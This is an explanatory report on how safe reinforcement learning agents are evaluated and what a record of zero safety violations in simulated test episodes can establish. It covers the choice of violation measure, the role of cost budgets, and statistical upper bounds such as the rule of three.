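# What zero observed violations establish in safe reinforcement learning evaluations

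## How safe reinforcement learning is tested and what a zero-violation record is used to argue

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a program that steers a robot, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward over time. Safe reinforcement learning adds safety limits, such as a ban on hitting people, speeding or entering places where the agent could do damage. Researchers run most of their tests in simulation, and their papers often report that a trained agent broke no safety limit in any test run. Whether such a result means that the agent is safe to deploy depends on how the tests work and on assumptions about the world outside them.

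### A robot among hazard zones

In a standard safe reinforcement learning task, a simulated robot moves around an arena to reach goals while avoiding hazard zones. In *CRAX*, a benchmark by Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), the robot is a small sphere that senses its surroundings through lidar and compass readings. The easiest level has twelve hazard zones, all of which the robot can roll through. Whenever it reaches a goal, a new one appears at a random place.

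The policy is the learned rule, usually a neural network, that maps what the robot observes to what it does next. An episode is one run of the policy from a reset to a terminal event or a time limit. At every step, the simulator returns a reward and a cost. The robot earns reward for progress towards the goal, with a bonus on arrival. The cost is zero outside the hazards and grows as the robot moves deeper into one, in proportion to max(0, 1 − distance/radius), where distance is measured from the robot to the hazard's centre. An episode's cost is the sum over its steps.

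Reward and cost conflict because the shortest way to a goal often leads through a hazard. Tomilin and colleagues plotted one episode for each of two algorithms. With PPO, a common algorithm that ignores cost, the robot drove straight through the hazards and reached 33 goals. With CRPO, which alternates between raising reward and lowering cost, the robot steered around most of the hazards and reached 31.

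The usual mathematical form of such a task is a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). It consists of the possible states and actions, the probabilities with which one state follows another, a reward function r, a cost function c, a cost budget d, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that gives later steps less weight. The learning problem is to find the policy that will

maximise E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ d,

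where E is the average over all the episodes that the policy could produce. The budget need not be zero. In CRAX it is 25 by default, which leaves the robot room to clip a few hazards. It also limits an average, so that if 95 episodes in a hundred cost 10 each and the other five cost 200 each, the mean is 19.5 and the policy is within budget. Some papers apply the budget to each single episode instead, and a reader has to check which of the two an author means.

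### The usual test

The task goes back to OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a suite of simulated environments for comparing algorithms. In the paper behind the suite, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the field's main formalism. They were concerned with safety during learning, and wrote that robots that work among people should never injure anyone while exploring. According to *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024), many benchmark studies since then have instead compared the reward and cost of the final policy after training.

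Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) followed with *Safety-Gymnasium*, which covers single-agent and multi-agent tasks, accepts camera images as well as sensor readings, and includes a library of 16 algorithms. Tomilin and colleagues call it the most widely used benchmark of its type. Their own benchmark, CRAX, inherits several of its tasks but runs evaluation episodes much faster by simulating them on graphics processors. Its peak speed is 25 to 180 times that of Safety-Gymnasium. They estimate that their whole evaluation takes two weeks on a single processor, compared with close to a year on Safety-Gymnasium.

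In a CRAX evaluation, researchers train an algorithm on a task for 500 million simulated steps. They do this ten times from scratch and get ten different policies, because each run has its own training seed, the random number that fixes the run. They then freeze each policy and run it for 128 evaluation episodes. They add up the reward and the cost of each episode, without discounting, and report the means. A policy counts as safe if its episodic cost stays below 25.

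Researchers repeat training with different seeds because training runs differ a great deal. Tomilin and colleagues trained every algorithm with 20 seeds on the eight easiest-level tasks and measured how the 95% confidence interval around the final score narrowed with more seeds. Its half-width was about 90% of the mean with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. On two tasks, three seeds gave a narrower interval than 20 did because the first three runs happened to agree. These intervals describe what an algorithm tends to produce, so they give a buyer only indirect evidence about the particular policy they receive.

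A policy can also be labelled "safe" without having learned anything about hazards. PPO-Lagrangian, which adds an adjustable penalty for cost to PPO, met the cost budget on every task at the two harder levels. But plain PPO, which does not account for cost, met it on two of the eight tasks at the easiest level, because the fastest behaviour it found there happened to incur little cost.

### Claims of zero violation

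In this report, a violation is an episode in which a stated safety condition fails. The condition has to be specified, because a violation could mean any cost at all or only cost above some budget. The number of violations is a different measure from the mean cost. A zero-violation record is an evaluation of n episodes in which the researchers observed no violations.

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2021) made an early and explicit claim of this kind in *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. They started from a problem with the ordinary cost signal, which is 1 when the agent does something dangerous and 0 otherwise. An agent learns about a danger from this signal only by running into it, and once it stops running into it, the signal disappears. In their Safety Gym experiments, the constrained comparison algorithms kept committing a small number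 of violations even with the budget set to zero.

Their own algorithm, safe set actor-critic (SSAC), replaces the signal with a safety index φ, a number that rises when an obstacle is near and the gap is closing. The policy must choose actions after which φ either drops by a set margin or stays below zero, so it receives a warning before the collision. Ma and colleagues proved that a policy that obeys this rule everywhere never leaves the safe region if a safe action always exists and the robot starts in that region. They also proved that training converges to a locally optimal solution, under further assumptions about learning rates and smoothness.

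Ma and colleagues base their claim that the trained policies reached zero violation in all environments on learning curves. Each point on a curve summarises the last 20 episodes of a run and averages over five seeds, so it covers 100 episodes from policies that were still in training. The curves stay at zero for a long stretch, so more than 100 episodes without violations support the claim, but they come from policies that were still changing. Ma and colleagues give no separate count of test episodes for a finished policy.

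In their second experiment, a left turn at a simulated road junction, about 0.5% cost remained. After watching the simulation, Ma and colleagues attributed this to a flaw in the traffic simulator, in which other cars occasionally drove into the agent's car after it had stopped. They may well be right, but this is still a decision about which collisions count, made after seeing the result.

Since then, papers have used "zero" in several senses. In *SB-TRPO* (2025), *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) and *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it is the optimisation target, set as the budget of a CMDP. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy the algorithm runs after an initial estimation phase has zero violation, and the total violation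 does not grow with the number of episodes. This result depends on the proof's assumptions and uses no test episodes. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) measures a violation rate, the share of episodes whose cost exceeds the budget, but does so over training.

Recent papers that state a number of evaluation episodes differ widely in how many they use. In *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026) trained policies on recorded data alone and tested three seeds for 20 episodes each. On ten of 26 tasks, their method's mean cost, as a fraction of the budget, is 0.00. This average is rounded, so with a budget of 10, a single cost of 1 in the 60 episodes would raise it by less than 0.002 and it would still be printed as 0.00. A comparison method in the same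 table has a cost of 0.00 on a task where its reward is also 0.00, the level of the worst episode in the dataset, so a policy can have a mean cost of 0.00 without performing its task well. Keswani and colleagues write that their policies satisfy the cost limits, and that the results show empirical safety under the benchmark's protocol rather than safety in every state.

In *CORE-RL*, GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) took the position of a customer who receives a finished policy from a vendor and cannot look inside it. They trained twelve policies on Safety-Gymnasium tasks, one for each pairing of four algorithms with three tasks, and froze them. They then ran each policy for 10,000 episodes and counted the episodes whose cost exceeded 100. One policy, which controlled a simulated four-legged walker with a speed limit, had no such episodes. The other eleven exceeded a cost of 100 in between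 2% and almost 100% of their episodes.

| Work | Policies behind each result | Episodes | What "zero" refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | five seeds, still in training | last 20 per seed at each point of the curve | any contact with a hazard or obstacle |
| Keswani and colleagues | three seeds | 20 per seed | mean cost, rounded to two decimals |
| GS and colleagues | one seed, frozen | 10,000 | episodes with cost above 100 |

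The walker's record of zero violations comes from the largest sample and also from the most lenient condition. It could have incurred a cost of 90 in every episode and still had no violations.

### From the record to the deployment decision

A zero-violation record is interesting mainly because people would like to conclude from it that a policy is safe to deploy. Ma and colleagues have deployment in mind when they write that tolerating a little danger is unacceptable once a policy controls something real, and they see potential for SSAC in safety-critical systems generally. The inference from "no violations in n episodes" to "this policy is safe to deploy" needs five premises.

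1. The count records the harm that matters.
2. The episodes are independent trials of one policy, fixed in advance.
3. The policy in the test is the policy in deployment, in the same form.
4. The test environment produces violations as often as the real one does.
5. Deployment stays within the exposure and the conditions of the test.

Therefore the policy's violation probability in use is acceptably low.

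One step in this argument uses the clean record to infer an upper bound on the violation probability p, the chance that an episode drawn from the test's own distribution contains a violation. If n independent episodes contain no violations, 3/n is approximately a 95% upper bound on p. The only effect of going from 100 episodes to 10,000 is to lower this bound from 3% to 0.03%.

The calculation is valid only if the episodes are independent trials of one fixed policy, which depends on how the test is designed. GS and colleagues trained each policy once and did not change it afterwards. They drew a new starting state for every episode and reset the simulator in between so that nothing carried over. The calculation does not apply when a team tests ten seeds and ships the one with the cleanest record, even if it runs each seed for longer, because the team has used the test results to choose the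 policy.

The bound also does not determine what counts as "acceptably low". GS and colleagues use the confidence level to express uncertainty about p, and a separate threshold to express how much risk the user will accept. They set that threshold at 0.05 and counted an episode as a failure if the agent either did not complete its task or exceeded its cost budget. One failed episode in twenty may be tolerable for a warehouse robot that sometimes stops short of its shelf, but it is far too many for a car at a junction. Whoever is responsible for the consequences should choose the threshold.

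The remaining premises concern conditions outside the test episodes, so even a million more episodes in the same simulator would not test them. In the example of the robot among hazards, engineers may compress its network to fit a small onboard computer or add a safety filter that overrides some of its actions, so the deployed system differs from the one they tested. On a real floor, the robot's sensors may misread a reflective surface that the simulator never contained. The robot may also run for thousands of episodes a week, or for one very long episode, when the test consisted of short runs with a reset after each.

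A violation count can miss the relevant harm. In a related CRAX task, the robot pushes a block to a goal among the same kind of hazards, but the cost function responds only to the robot, so the block can pass through every hazard zone without adding to the episode's cost. That rule is sensible if the zones represent rough ground that might tip the robot over, but if they represent people, the robot can push the block into someone in every episode and still record zero violations.

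## What counts as a violation

The first premise of the deployment argument is that the violation count measures the harm that matters. A simulator returns a cost at each step, and the evaluator must use those costs to judge each episode and score the policy. There are several ways to do this, and the same policy can score perfectly under one and terribly under another.

### Four measures of the same costs

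Write C for the cost of one episode, summed over its steps. Papers build four quantities from it, which are easy to mix up:

- Mean episodic cost, E[C], is the average cost of an episode. A CMDP limits this quantity, usually with discounting.
- Cost per step is the total cost of all episodes divided by the total number of steps.
- The chance of exceeding a budget, P(C > d), is the long-run share of episodes that cost more than d.
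- The chance of any cost, P(C > 0), is the long-run share of episodes in which at least one step has a cost.

The two chances are violation probabilities, each with its own condition. The mean and the cost per step are not probabilities, and neither can be converted into one without knowing how the cost is spread over episodes. Suppose that every episode lasts 1,000 steps and that each unsafe step costs 1. A mean of 25 then fits very different policies:

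| Behaviour | Mean episodic cost | Cost per step | Chance of cost above 25 | Chance of any cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 unsafe steps in every episode | 25 | 0.025 | 0% | 100% |
| 50 unsafe steps in half of the episodes | 25 | 0.025 | 50% | 50% |
| 1,000 unsafe steps in 2.5% of episodes | 25 | 0.025 | 2.5% | 2.5% |

The policy in the top row has no violations if a violation means a cost above 25, but it has one in every episode if any cost counts. The policy in the bottom row is safe in 39 of 40 episodes and unsafe throughout the other.

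The right column to use depends on what a unit of cost represents. If it represents wear on a tyre, harm is proportional to cost and the mean is a fair summary. If it represents contact with a person, the first contact may do most of the harm, so the last column is the right one.

Cost per step adds no information to the mean episode cost when all episodes have the same length, but it can when episodes end early. For example, a walking robot might break its speed limit on 20 of its first 100 steps and then fall over, ending the episode. The fall keeps its episode cost at 20, within a budget of 25, but its cost per step is 0.2, eight times what that budget allows over a full episode of 1,000 steps.

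### Zero on average, and nearly zero

*SB-TRPO* is about tasks in which any cost means a catastrophe, such as a robot hitting a person. The condition that the researchers want is

P(cₜ > 0 at some step t) = 0,

which says that the policy almost surely (with probability 1) never reaches an unsafe state. Standard algorithms cannot work with this condition directly, so the researchers replace it with a CMDP whose budget is zero, which turns the constraint into E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] = 0.

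The replacement loses nothing, because costs cannot be negative. If a policy had a one-in-a-million chance of incurring a cost of 1 at step 10, that chance would add γ¹⁰/1,000,000 to the expected cost, and no negative cost in another episode could cancel it. An expected cost of exactly zero therefore means that the probability of a violation is zero.

An expected cost close to zero is much weaker. If every violating episode costs at least m, the violating episodes alone contribute at least m × P(violation) to the mean, and so

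P(violation) ≤ E[C]/m.

By Markov's inequality, if every violation costs at least m, the fraction of episodes with a violation is at most the mean episode cost divided by m. With m = 1, a mean of 0.03 allows violations in up to 3% of episodes, and the policy reaches that limit if each violating episode costs exactly 1. If each cost 30 instead, the same mean would correspond to one violating episode in a thousand. Where cost grows with depth, as in the hazard zones that Tomilin and colleagues use, a brief graze might cost only 0.01. The limit then exceeds 100%, so a mean of 0.03 would be compatible with a violation in every episode.

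Discounting makes a small cost even harder to interpret. With a discount factor of 0.99, the value GS and colleagues used in training, a cost of 1 at step 500 counts as 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.007. A policy that hit something only at step 500 of every episode would have a discounted cost of about 0.007 and a violation probability of 1. An expected discounted cost of exactly zero is still equivalent to a violation probability of zero, but an evaluator who wants to count violations should add up the raw costs.

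*SB-TRPO* includes results in which the mean cost and the violation rate rank two algorithms in opposite orders. The task is a simulated swimmer with a speed limit, and the paper defines safety probability as the share of episodes with no cost. CUP, an older algorithm that pulls each update back towards the budget, had a mean cost of 0.14 and a safety probability of 0.90. The paper's own algorithm had a mean cost of 0.87 and a safety probability of 0.98. CUP thus had about a sixth of the mean cost but five times the violation rate. Dividing the mean cost by the violation rate gives the average cost of a violating episode, which is about 1.4 for CUP and 44 for the new algorithm.

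This ranking is weak evidence of how the two algorithms compare. The figures are averages over five seeds and the last 50 episodes of training. The new algorithm's mean cost has a standard deviation of 3.24, so a few bad episodes may account for most of that mean.

If the measured mean cost is exactly zero, no episode in the sample had a cost, but the expected cost may still be above zero. The result is equivalent to a record of zero violations and needs the same confidence bound.

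### Whether the budget should be zero

A positive budget makes sense when some cost is acceptable, such as battery drain in a robot that has to finish its job before the battery runs down. *SB-TRPO* objects to positive budgets, such as the customary 25, in tasks where the cost represents a disaster. It argues that no amount of disaster is acceptable in those tasks, so the number 25 cannot be part of the requirement. The budget is a setting of the algorithm that has been written into the problem statement, and its best value varies from task to task.

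They tested this by retraining the comparison algorithms with a budget of 15 instead of zero. On the easier tasks, the policies used up the budget and became significantly less safe without earning much more reward. On the harder tasks, reward rose modestly and safety clearly fell.

One reply is that zero may be impossible to achieve. If hazards can appear underneath the robot, or another driver can run into a stationary car, as at Ma and colleagues' simulated junction, there may be no policy with an expected cost of zero, and then the optimisation problem has no solution. *SB-TRPO* proves that, in a decision process with finitely many states and actions, an idealised version of its algorithm converges to the lowest cost that any policy can achieve, even if that cost is positive.

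Another reply is that a budget of zero can stop a policy from learning its task. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), a widely used algorithm, looks for the best policy within budget among those close to the current one. If none of these is within budget, it switches to a recovery step that lowers cost and ignores reward. The researchers give a small example in which this goes wrong. To reach the reward, the agent must pass through a second state, where one action is safe and another risks a cost. The best policy enters that state and takes the safe action. An untrained policy tries both actions, so it has a positive cost and CPO goes into recovery. The quickest way to cut the cost is to stay out of the second state, so CPO never makes the agent more likely to enter it than it was at the start, and the agent gives up reward it could have earned at zero cost.

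Lagrangian algorithms raise their penalty on cost when cost is above budget and lower it when cost is below. When the budget is zero, cost can never be below it, so the penalty never falls, and the outcome depends heavily on the penalty's initial value.

The paper's own experiments support this reply. On a task where a small robot has to reach goals among many hazards, the policies that CPO trained with a budget of zero had no cost in 86% of episodes, but their average reward was −1.5. The new algorithm reached a reward of 2.4, but only 68% of its episodes were free of cost. Its mean cost was 18, so its policies would count as safe under a benchmark with a budget of 25, even though about a third of their episodes had some cost. All eleven algorithms had a target of zero, but none came close to perfect safety on the harder tasks. The researchers recommend adding safeguards at deployment.

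The difficulty with learning is a reason to train with a positive budget, but not to use one when counting violations in the test. A team can train with whatever budget works best and then count every test episode with any cost as a violation. The training target and the test condition often differ anyway. Keswani and colleagues, for example, mark every state with any cost as unsafe and train a network to estimate the worst state the robot will reach. Their method therefore aims for zero cost, but the benchmark they use scores it by mean cost against a positive budget.

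If some contact is unavoidable, every policy will fail a test that forbids all contact, including the best one available. Someone then has to decide how much contact, and how hard, is tolerable for the people or equipment involved. A team that adopts a budget of 25 from a benchmark has not made that decision.

### How often and by how much

Once a budget is positive, a policy can exceed it rarely or often, and by a little or a lot. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) measured both how often and by how much in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*. In-context reinforcement learning uses a network whose weights stay fixed after training. The network takes the record of its earlier episodes as input, and its behaviour on an unfamiliar task improves as that record grows.

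In the Ant task, a simulated four-legged walker has to discover its speed limit from the costs it incurs. Each deployment lasts ten episodes, with one unfamiliar speed limit and a cost budget that the researchers draw at random. A violation is an episode whose cost exceeds that deployment's budget. Because budgets differ, the mean cost is a poor measure of violations. An episode with a cost of 20 is a violation if the budget is 10, but not if it is 30.

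Kwon and colleagues compared two methods. Safe AD imitates the recorded learning of a teacher policy. A-Lag does the same but also makes actions less likely when it predicts a high cost for them, and it strengthens this correction after each episode that goes over budget. They measured the violation rate and the excess cost, which is the average amount by which episodes exceed their budgets, counting zero for episodes that stay within them. The two are linked by

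E[max(0, C − d)] = P(C > d) × E[C − d | C > d],

or excess cost = violation rate × average overshoot of a violating episode.

| Task and method | Violation rate | Average overshoot | Excess cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, A-Lag | 0.184 | about 12 | about 2.2 |
| Ant, Safe AD | 0.356 | about 6 | about 2.2 |
| HalfCheetah, A-Lag | 0.158 | about 13 | about 2.0 |
| HalfCheetah, Safe AD | 0.123 | about 20 | about 2.5 |

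On Ant, Safe AD and A-Lag have the same excess cost, but Safe AD goes over budget almost twice as often. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, A-Lag has lower mean and excess costs but goes over budget more often. On Ant, adding the adaptive correction to A-Lag lowered the violation rate from 0.210 to 0.184 but raised the excess cost from 1.56 to 2.23.

If every breach of the budget has the same consequence, such as an emergency stop on a production line, A-Lag is about twice as safe on Ant. If damage grows in proportion to the overshoot, the two methods are equally safe. If only very large overshoots do damage, Safe AD could be the better choice, but an average overshoot is not enough to tell.

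When no episode exceeds its budget, the violation rate and the excess cost are both zero, so this ambiguity disappears. The meaning of that result still depends on how high the budget was.

### Ten thousand episodes with a budget of 100

GS and colleagues designed their test so that a policy could not hide one kind of failure behind another. A policy can avoid every safety violation by ending its episodes at once, and it can complete every task by ignoring the safety limit. Their definition of failure therefore covers both:

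failure = (task not completed) or (C > d).

The customer defines the task and the budget. In the goal tasks, the robot must reach its goal, and an episode that ends early also counts as a task failure.

GS and colleagues trained each of the twelve policies for ten million steps. TRPO, a relative of PPO that limits how far each update can change the policy, ignores cost, as PPO does. They trained the Lagrangian versions of both with a cost limit of 25. In the test, they set d to 100 and ran each policy for 10,000 episodes without added noise.

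| Task | Policy | Task failure | Safety failure (cost above 100) | Unified failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyAnt | PPO | 15.55% | 97.51% | 99.13% |
| | PPO-Lagrangian | 1.58% | 79.72% | 80.93% |
| | TRPO | 1.46% | 99.78% | 99.88% |
| | TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.81% | 0.00% | 0.81% |
| SafetyCar | PPO | 0.00% | 19.52% | 19.52% |
| | PPO-Lagrangian | 10.10% | 3.74% | 13.69% |
| | TRPO | 0.00% | 19.70% | 19.70% |
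| | TRPO-Lagrangian | 1.64% | 3.00% | 4.60% |
| SafetyPointGoal | PPO | 0.00% | 10.60% | 10.60% |
| | PPO-Lagrangian | 5.80% | 2.02% | 7.75% |
| | TRPO | 0.00% | 12.28% | 12.28% |
| | TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.80% | 2.09% | 2.87% |

Judged on the task alone, TRPO failed in only 1.46% of SafetyAnt episodes, but it broke the safety budget in all but 22 of 10,000. The unified measure also shows how much of a policy's safety gain is offset by task failures. On SafetyPointGoal, the PPO-Lagrangian policy exceeded the budget in 2.02% of episodes, compared with 10.60% for plain PPO, but it failed to reach the goal in 5.80%, while plain PPO always reached it. These failures offset about two-thirds of the improvement in safety. Each result comes from a single training run, so the differences may not hold for the algorithms in general.

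Only the TRPO-Lagrangian policies on SafetyAnt and SafetyPointGoal passed the test, which required an upper confidence bound on unified failure of at most 5%. The TRPO-Lagrangian policy on SafetyCar narrowly failed.

The TRPO-Lagrangian policy on SafetyAnt, the walker with no observed violations, was tested with a budget four times its training limit. GS and colleagues report that its mean cost over the noise-free episodes was 29.67, which is above the limit it was trained to respect.

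The mean also puts a floor under the violation counts that a stricter condition would have given. No episode cost more than 100, so even if every episode with any cost had cost the full 100, at least 29.67% of episodes must have had some cost to produce that mean. A similar calculation works for a budget of 25. If a share q of the episodes cost more than 25, the mean can be at most

25(1 − q) + 100q = 25 + 75q.

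For the mean to reach 29.67, q, the share of episodes that exceed a budget of 25, must be at least 6.2%. The same 10,000 episodes therefore contain no violations of a budget of 100, at least 620 violations of a budget of 25, and at least 2,967 episodes in which the robot broke its speed limit. These are the minimums that fit the published mean, and the real counts may be far higher. When GS and colleagues included small disturbances and averaged over the conditions, lowering the budget from 100 to 25 raised their upper bound on this policy's unified failure rate from 3% to 80%.

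A budget of 100 may suit a customer for whom brief speeding is harmless, but the 0.00% in the table gives no assurance to one who needs the robot to stay below the limit at all times.

### A robot that never moves

As long as no hazard reaches it, a robot that stands still on a safe patch of floor has zero mean cost and zero cost per step, never exceeds any budget, and scores perfectly on all four measures. It does not score perfectly under the unified definition, because it fails its task in every episode. *SB-TRPO* uses a similar measure, the safe reward, which averages reward over all episodes but counts the reward as zero in any episode with a violation. A robot that earns no reward therefore cannot get a good safe reward just by avoiding violations.

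A policy that never acts is easy to notice, but one that acts in some episodes and does nothing useful in others can look moderately safe. *ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this for simulated robot arms doing household jobs, such as taking an object out of a cluttered space without knocking anything over or closing a jar before lifting it. A monitor checks the safety rules against the simulator's physical state at every step. It does not interrupt the arm after a violation, so the arm can break a rule and still complete the job.

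The policies were foundation models for manipulation, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. They were not safe reinforcement learning agents and had no cost signal to learn from, so their results don't show how well algorithms such as PPO-Lagrangian work. But the problem of how to count violations is the same for both.

Peng and colleagues ran three of these models as their developers had released them. The models broke no rule in 78% to 83% of episodes, but they completed at most 1.8% of the tasks. In episodes where the arm touched an object that mattered to the task, which Peng and colleagues called engaged, the models broke a rule 30% to 54% of the time. In half to four-fifths of the episodes without a violation, the arm never touched such an object.

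The overall violation rate is a product:

violation rate = share of engaged episodes × violation rate when engaged.

The model π₀.₅ engaged in 41% of episodes and broke a rule in 54% of those, or about 22% overall. After Peng and colleagues trained it further on safe demonstrations, it engaged in 84% of episodes and broke a rule in 21% of those, or about 17.5% overall. The extra training also made another model, SmolVLA, safer when engaged, but SmolVLA engaged so much more often that its overall violation rate rose from 16.8% to 37.3%. A household that switched to the new version of SmolVLA would therefore see more broken rules, but it would be a mistake to infer from the overall rate that the old version handled objects more carefully.

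The overall rate predicts how much harm a policy will do if it engages as often as it did in the test. The rate when engaged is more informative about a policy that will have to do the job every time. However, a policy's own behavior determines which episodes count as engaged, so one that only reaches for easy objects will look careful.

Peng and colleagues also wrote their ordering rules so that an arm that never lifts the jar does not break the rule about closing it first. That is reasonable for a jar on a kitchen table, but a car that stops in the middle of a junction is dangerous because it is standing still. Unless the evaluator adds a cost for blocking the road, that episode will count as violation-free.

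## The upper bound when no violations are observed

Once an evaluator has fixed the safety condition, each test episode either contains a violation or does not. If a policy completes all n episodes without a violation, its violation probability p may be zero, or p may be above zero and the policy was lucky. The upper bound is the value of p above which n episodes without a violation would be implausible.

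### The rule of three

If each episode has probability p of a violation and the episodes are independent, the probability of no violations in n episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. A policy that violates in 1% of episodes therefore has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of completing 100 episodes without a violation. The chance is 13% for a policy that violates in 2% of episodes and just under 5% for one that violates in 3%.

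By convention, statisticians draw the line at 5% and reject any value of p that would make the clean record less likely than that. The line lies where

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is close to 2.996/n, or 3/n after rounding. This approximation, called the rule of three, is conservative because it always gives a slightly larger value than the exact formula.

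The rule became known through medicine. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained it to doctors in a 1983 article, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything Alright?* If none of the 1,500 people in a drug trial has a certain side effect, the rule gives 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 500 similar people would have it. In the table below, test episodes replace patients.

| Clean episodes | Exact 95% bound | Rule of three | Upper end of a two-sided 95% interval |
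|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% | 30.8% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% | 11.6% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% | 3.62% |
| 500 | 0.60% | 0.6% | 0.74% |
| 1,500 | 0.20% | 0.2% | 0.25% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.04% |

The last column is higher because a two-sided interval divides the 5% chance of error between its two ends. Its upper end is the value of p that solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.025, which is about 3.7/n. When there are no violations, the lower end is zero, so the 2.5% set aside for it is unused. An evaluator who only wants to know how high p could be should use the one-sided bound.

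Papers do not always state whether a bound is one-sided or two-sided. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives a one-sided upper bound of 13.9% on the failure probability after 20 trials without a failure. For the same result, it also gives a two-sided lower bound of 83.2% on the success probability, which allows a failure probability of up to 16.8%. The survey points out that the two bounds use different conventions.

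### How many episodes a claim needs

Solving the equation for n instead gives the number of clean episodes that supports a chosen limit on p:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

| Claim | 90% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| p is at most 5% | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| p is at most 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| p is at most 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% takes about 50% more episodes, while lowering the upper bound tenfold takes ten times as many.

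These are the smallest possible tests, and good policies often fail them. A policy that violates in 0.1% of episodes has a tenth of the violation rate that a 1% limit allows, but it still has a 26% chance of at least one violation in 299 episodes. To avoid rejecting such policies, an evaluator has to run a longer test that allows a few violations.

Clopper and Pearson published the exact bound for that case in 1934. If k of the n episodes contain a violation, the bound is the value of p at which k or fewer violations would occur with probability 0.05:

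Σ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ = 0.05, summed over j = 0, …, k,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j episodes out of n. With k = 0, only the term (1 − p)ⁿ remains, and the result is the formula behind the rule of three. For larger k, software finds p as the 95th percentile of a Beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k. (Beta distributions are a family of probability distributions over the numbers between 0 and 1.) In a test of 100 episodes the bound is 2.95% with no violations, 4.66% with one, 6.16% with two and 7.57% with three.

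GS and colleagues observed zero violations in 10,000 trials of their simulated walker, and the upper bound they report agrees with the formula. They worked at 90% confidence and divided the 10% chance of error equally among nine noise settings, so the bound is 1 − (0.1/9)^(1/10,000), or 0.00045 (0.045%), which appears in their table as 0.0004.

To show with 90% confidence that a policy violates in less than 5% of episodes, a test needs 45 episodes if it allows no violations, 77 if it allows one, 105 if it allows two, 306 if it allows ten, and 1,202 if it allows fifty. Good policies are more likely to pass the longer tests. A policy that violates in 1% of episodes has a 64% chance of passing the 45-episode test and a 91% chance of passing the 105-episode test. A policy that violates in 5% of episodes has at most a 10% chance of passing either. The evaluator has to choose the test in advance,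 because extending a 45-episode test after seeing a violation gives a bad policy more than one chance to pass.

### Intervals that fail near zero

Many textbooks and software packages use a simpler interval based on the normal distribution. If p̂ is the observed violation rate, the interval is

p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

When p̂ is zero, this formula gives 0 ± 0 for any n, so three episodes without a violation would prove that a policy is perfectly safe. The formula fails because it uses the observed rate to estimate how much that rate varies from one test to the next, and this estimate is zero when the observed rate is zero.

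The failure is serious even in tests of moderate size. A policy that violates in 1% of episodes shows no violations in 37% of 100-episode tests, and the interval then contains only zero. It therefore misses the true value at least 37% of the time, although its nominal error rate is 5%. GS and colleagues rejected it for this reason.

The Wilson interval is a better approximation that still has a sensible width when no violations are observed. For 0 violations in 10 trials, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 0 to 28%, while the exact two-sided interval extends to 31%. If the true rate were just above the Wilson limit, 3.9% of 10-trial tests would show no violations, more than the 2.5% that a two-sided 95% interval should allow.

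That difference is small, but it matters when a proof depends on the interval. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) builds safety filters for agents whose sensors sometimes misidentify the current state. It combines many intervals into one guarantee, so each interval must reach its stated confidence at every sample size. It uses Clopper-Pearson intervals, which are wider than Wilson intervals, because Wilson intervals can fall below their stated confidence when the true probability is near zero or one.

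### What 95% confidence means

The 95% describes how often the method gives a correct bound. For a given policy and test distribution, p is fixed and the sample of episodes varies. If a team repeated its whole test many times with fresh episodes and calculated a new bound each time, at least 95% of the bounds would be at or above the true p, whatever its value. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) defines its confidence intervals in the same way, with the probability taken over the draw of the evaluation sample.

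The chance that a policy with 100 clean episodes has a violation probability below 3% also depends on what kinds of policies people test, so the 95% upper bound does not imply that this chance is 95%.

Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 policies for 100 episodes each. Ten of them never violate a constraint, and the other 990 violate one in 4% of episodes. The ten good policies all have clean records. Each of the others has a 1.7% chance of a clean record, so about 17 of them have one too. The laboratory now has about 27 policies with an upper bound of 2.95%, and the bound is wrong for about 63% of them. The method still meets its 95% confidence level, because the bound failed for only about 17 of the 1,000 policies tested.

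Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, measured the same effect with a different kind of certificate. They select recorded robot trajectories to train on and want at most 25% of the selection to be unsafe. Their procedure uses 200 randomly chosen trajectories with safety labels, and either certifies a selection or issues no certificate. It guarantees that the chance of a false certificate is at most 10%. To check this, they drew the sample 2,000 times for each of three training seeds on each task.

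On the PointGoal1 task, 65% of the draws led to a certificate, and 7% of those certificates were false. On PointGoal2, only 5% of the draws led to a certificate, but all 283 certificates were false. None of the selections the procedure could certify on PointGoal2 was clean enough, so it issued a certificate only when a sample happened to look better than the data it came from. The guarantee still held on both tasks, because fewer than 5% of all draws produced a false certificate.

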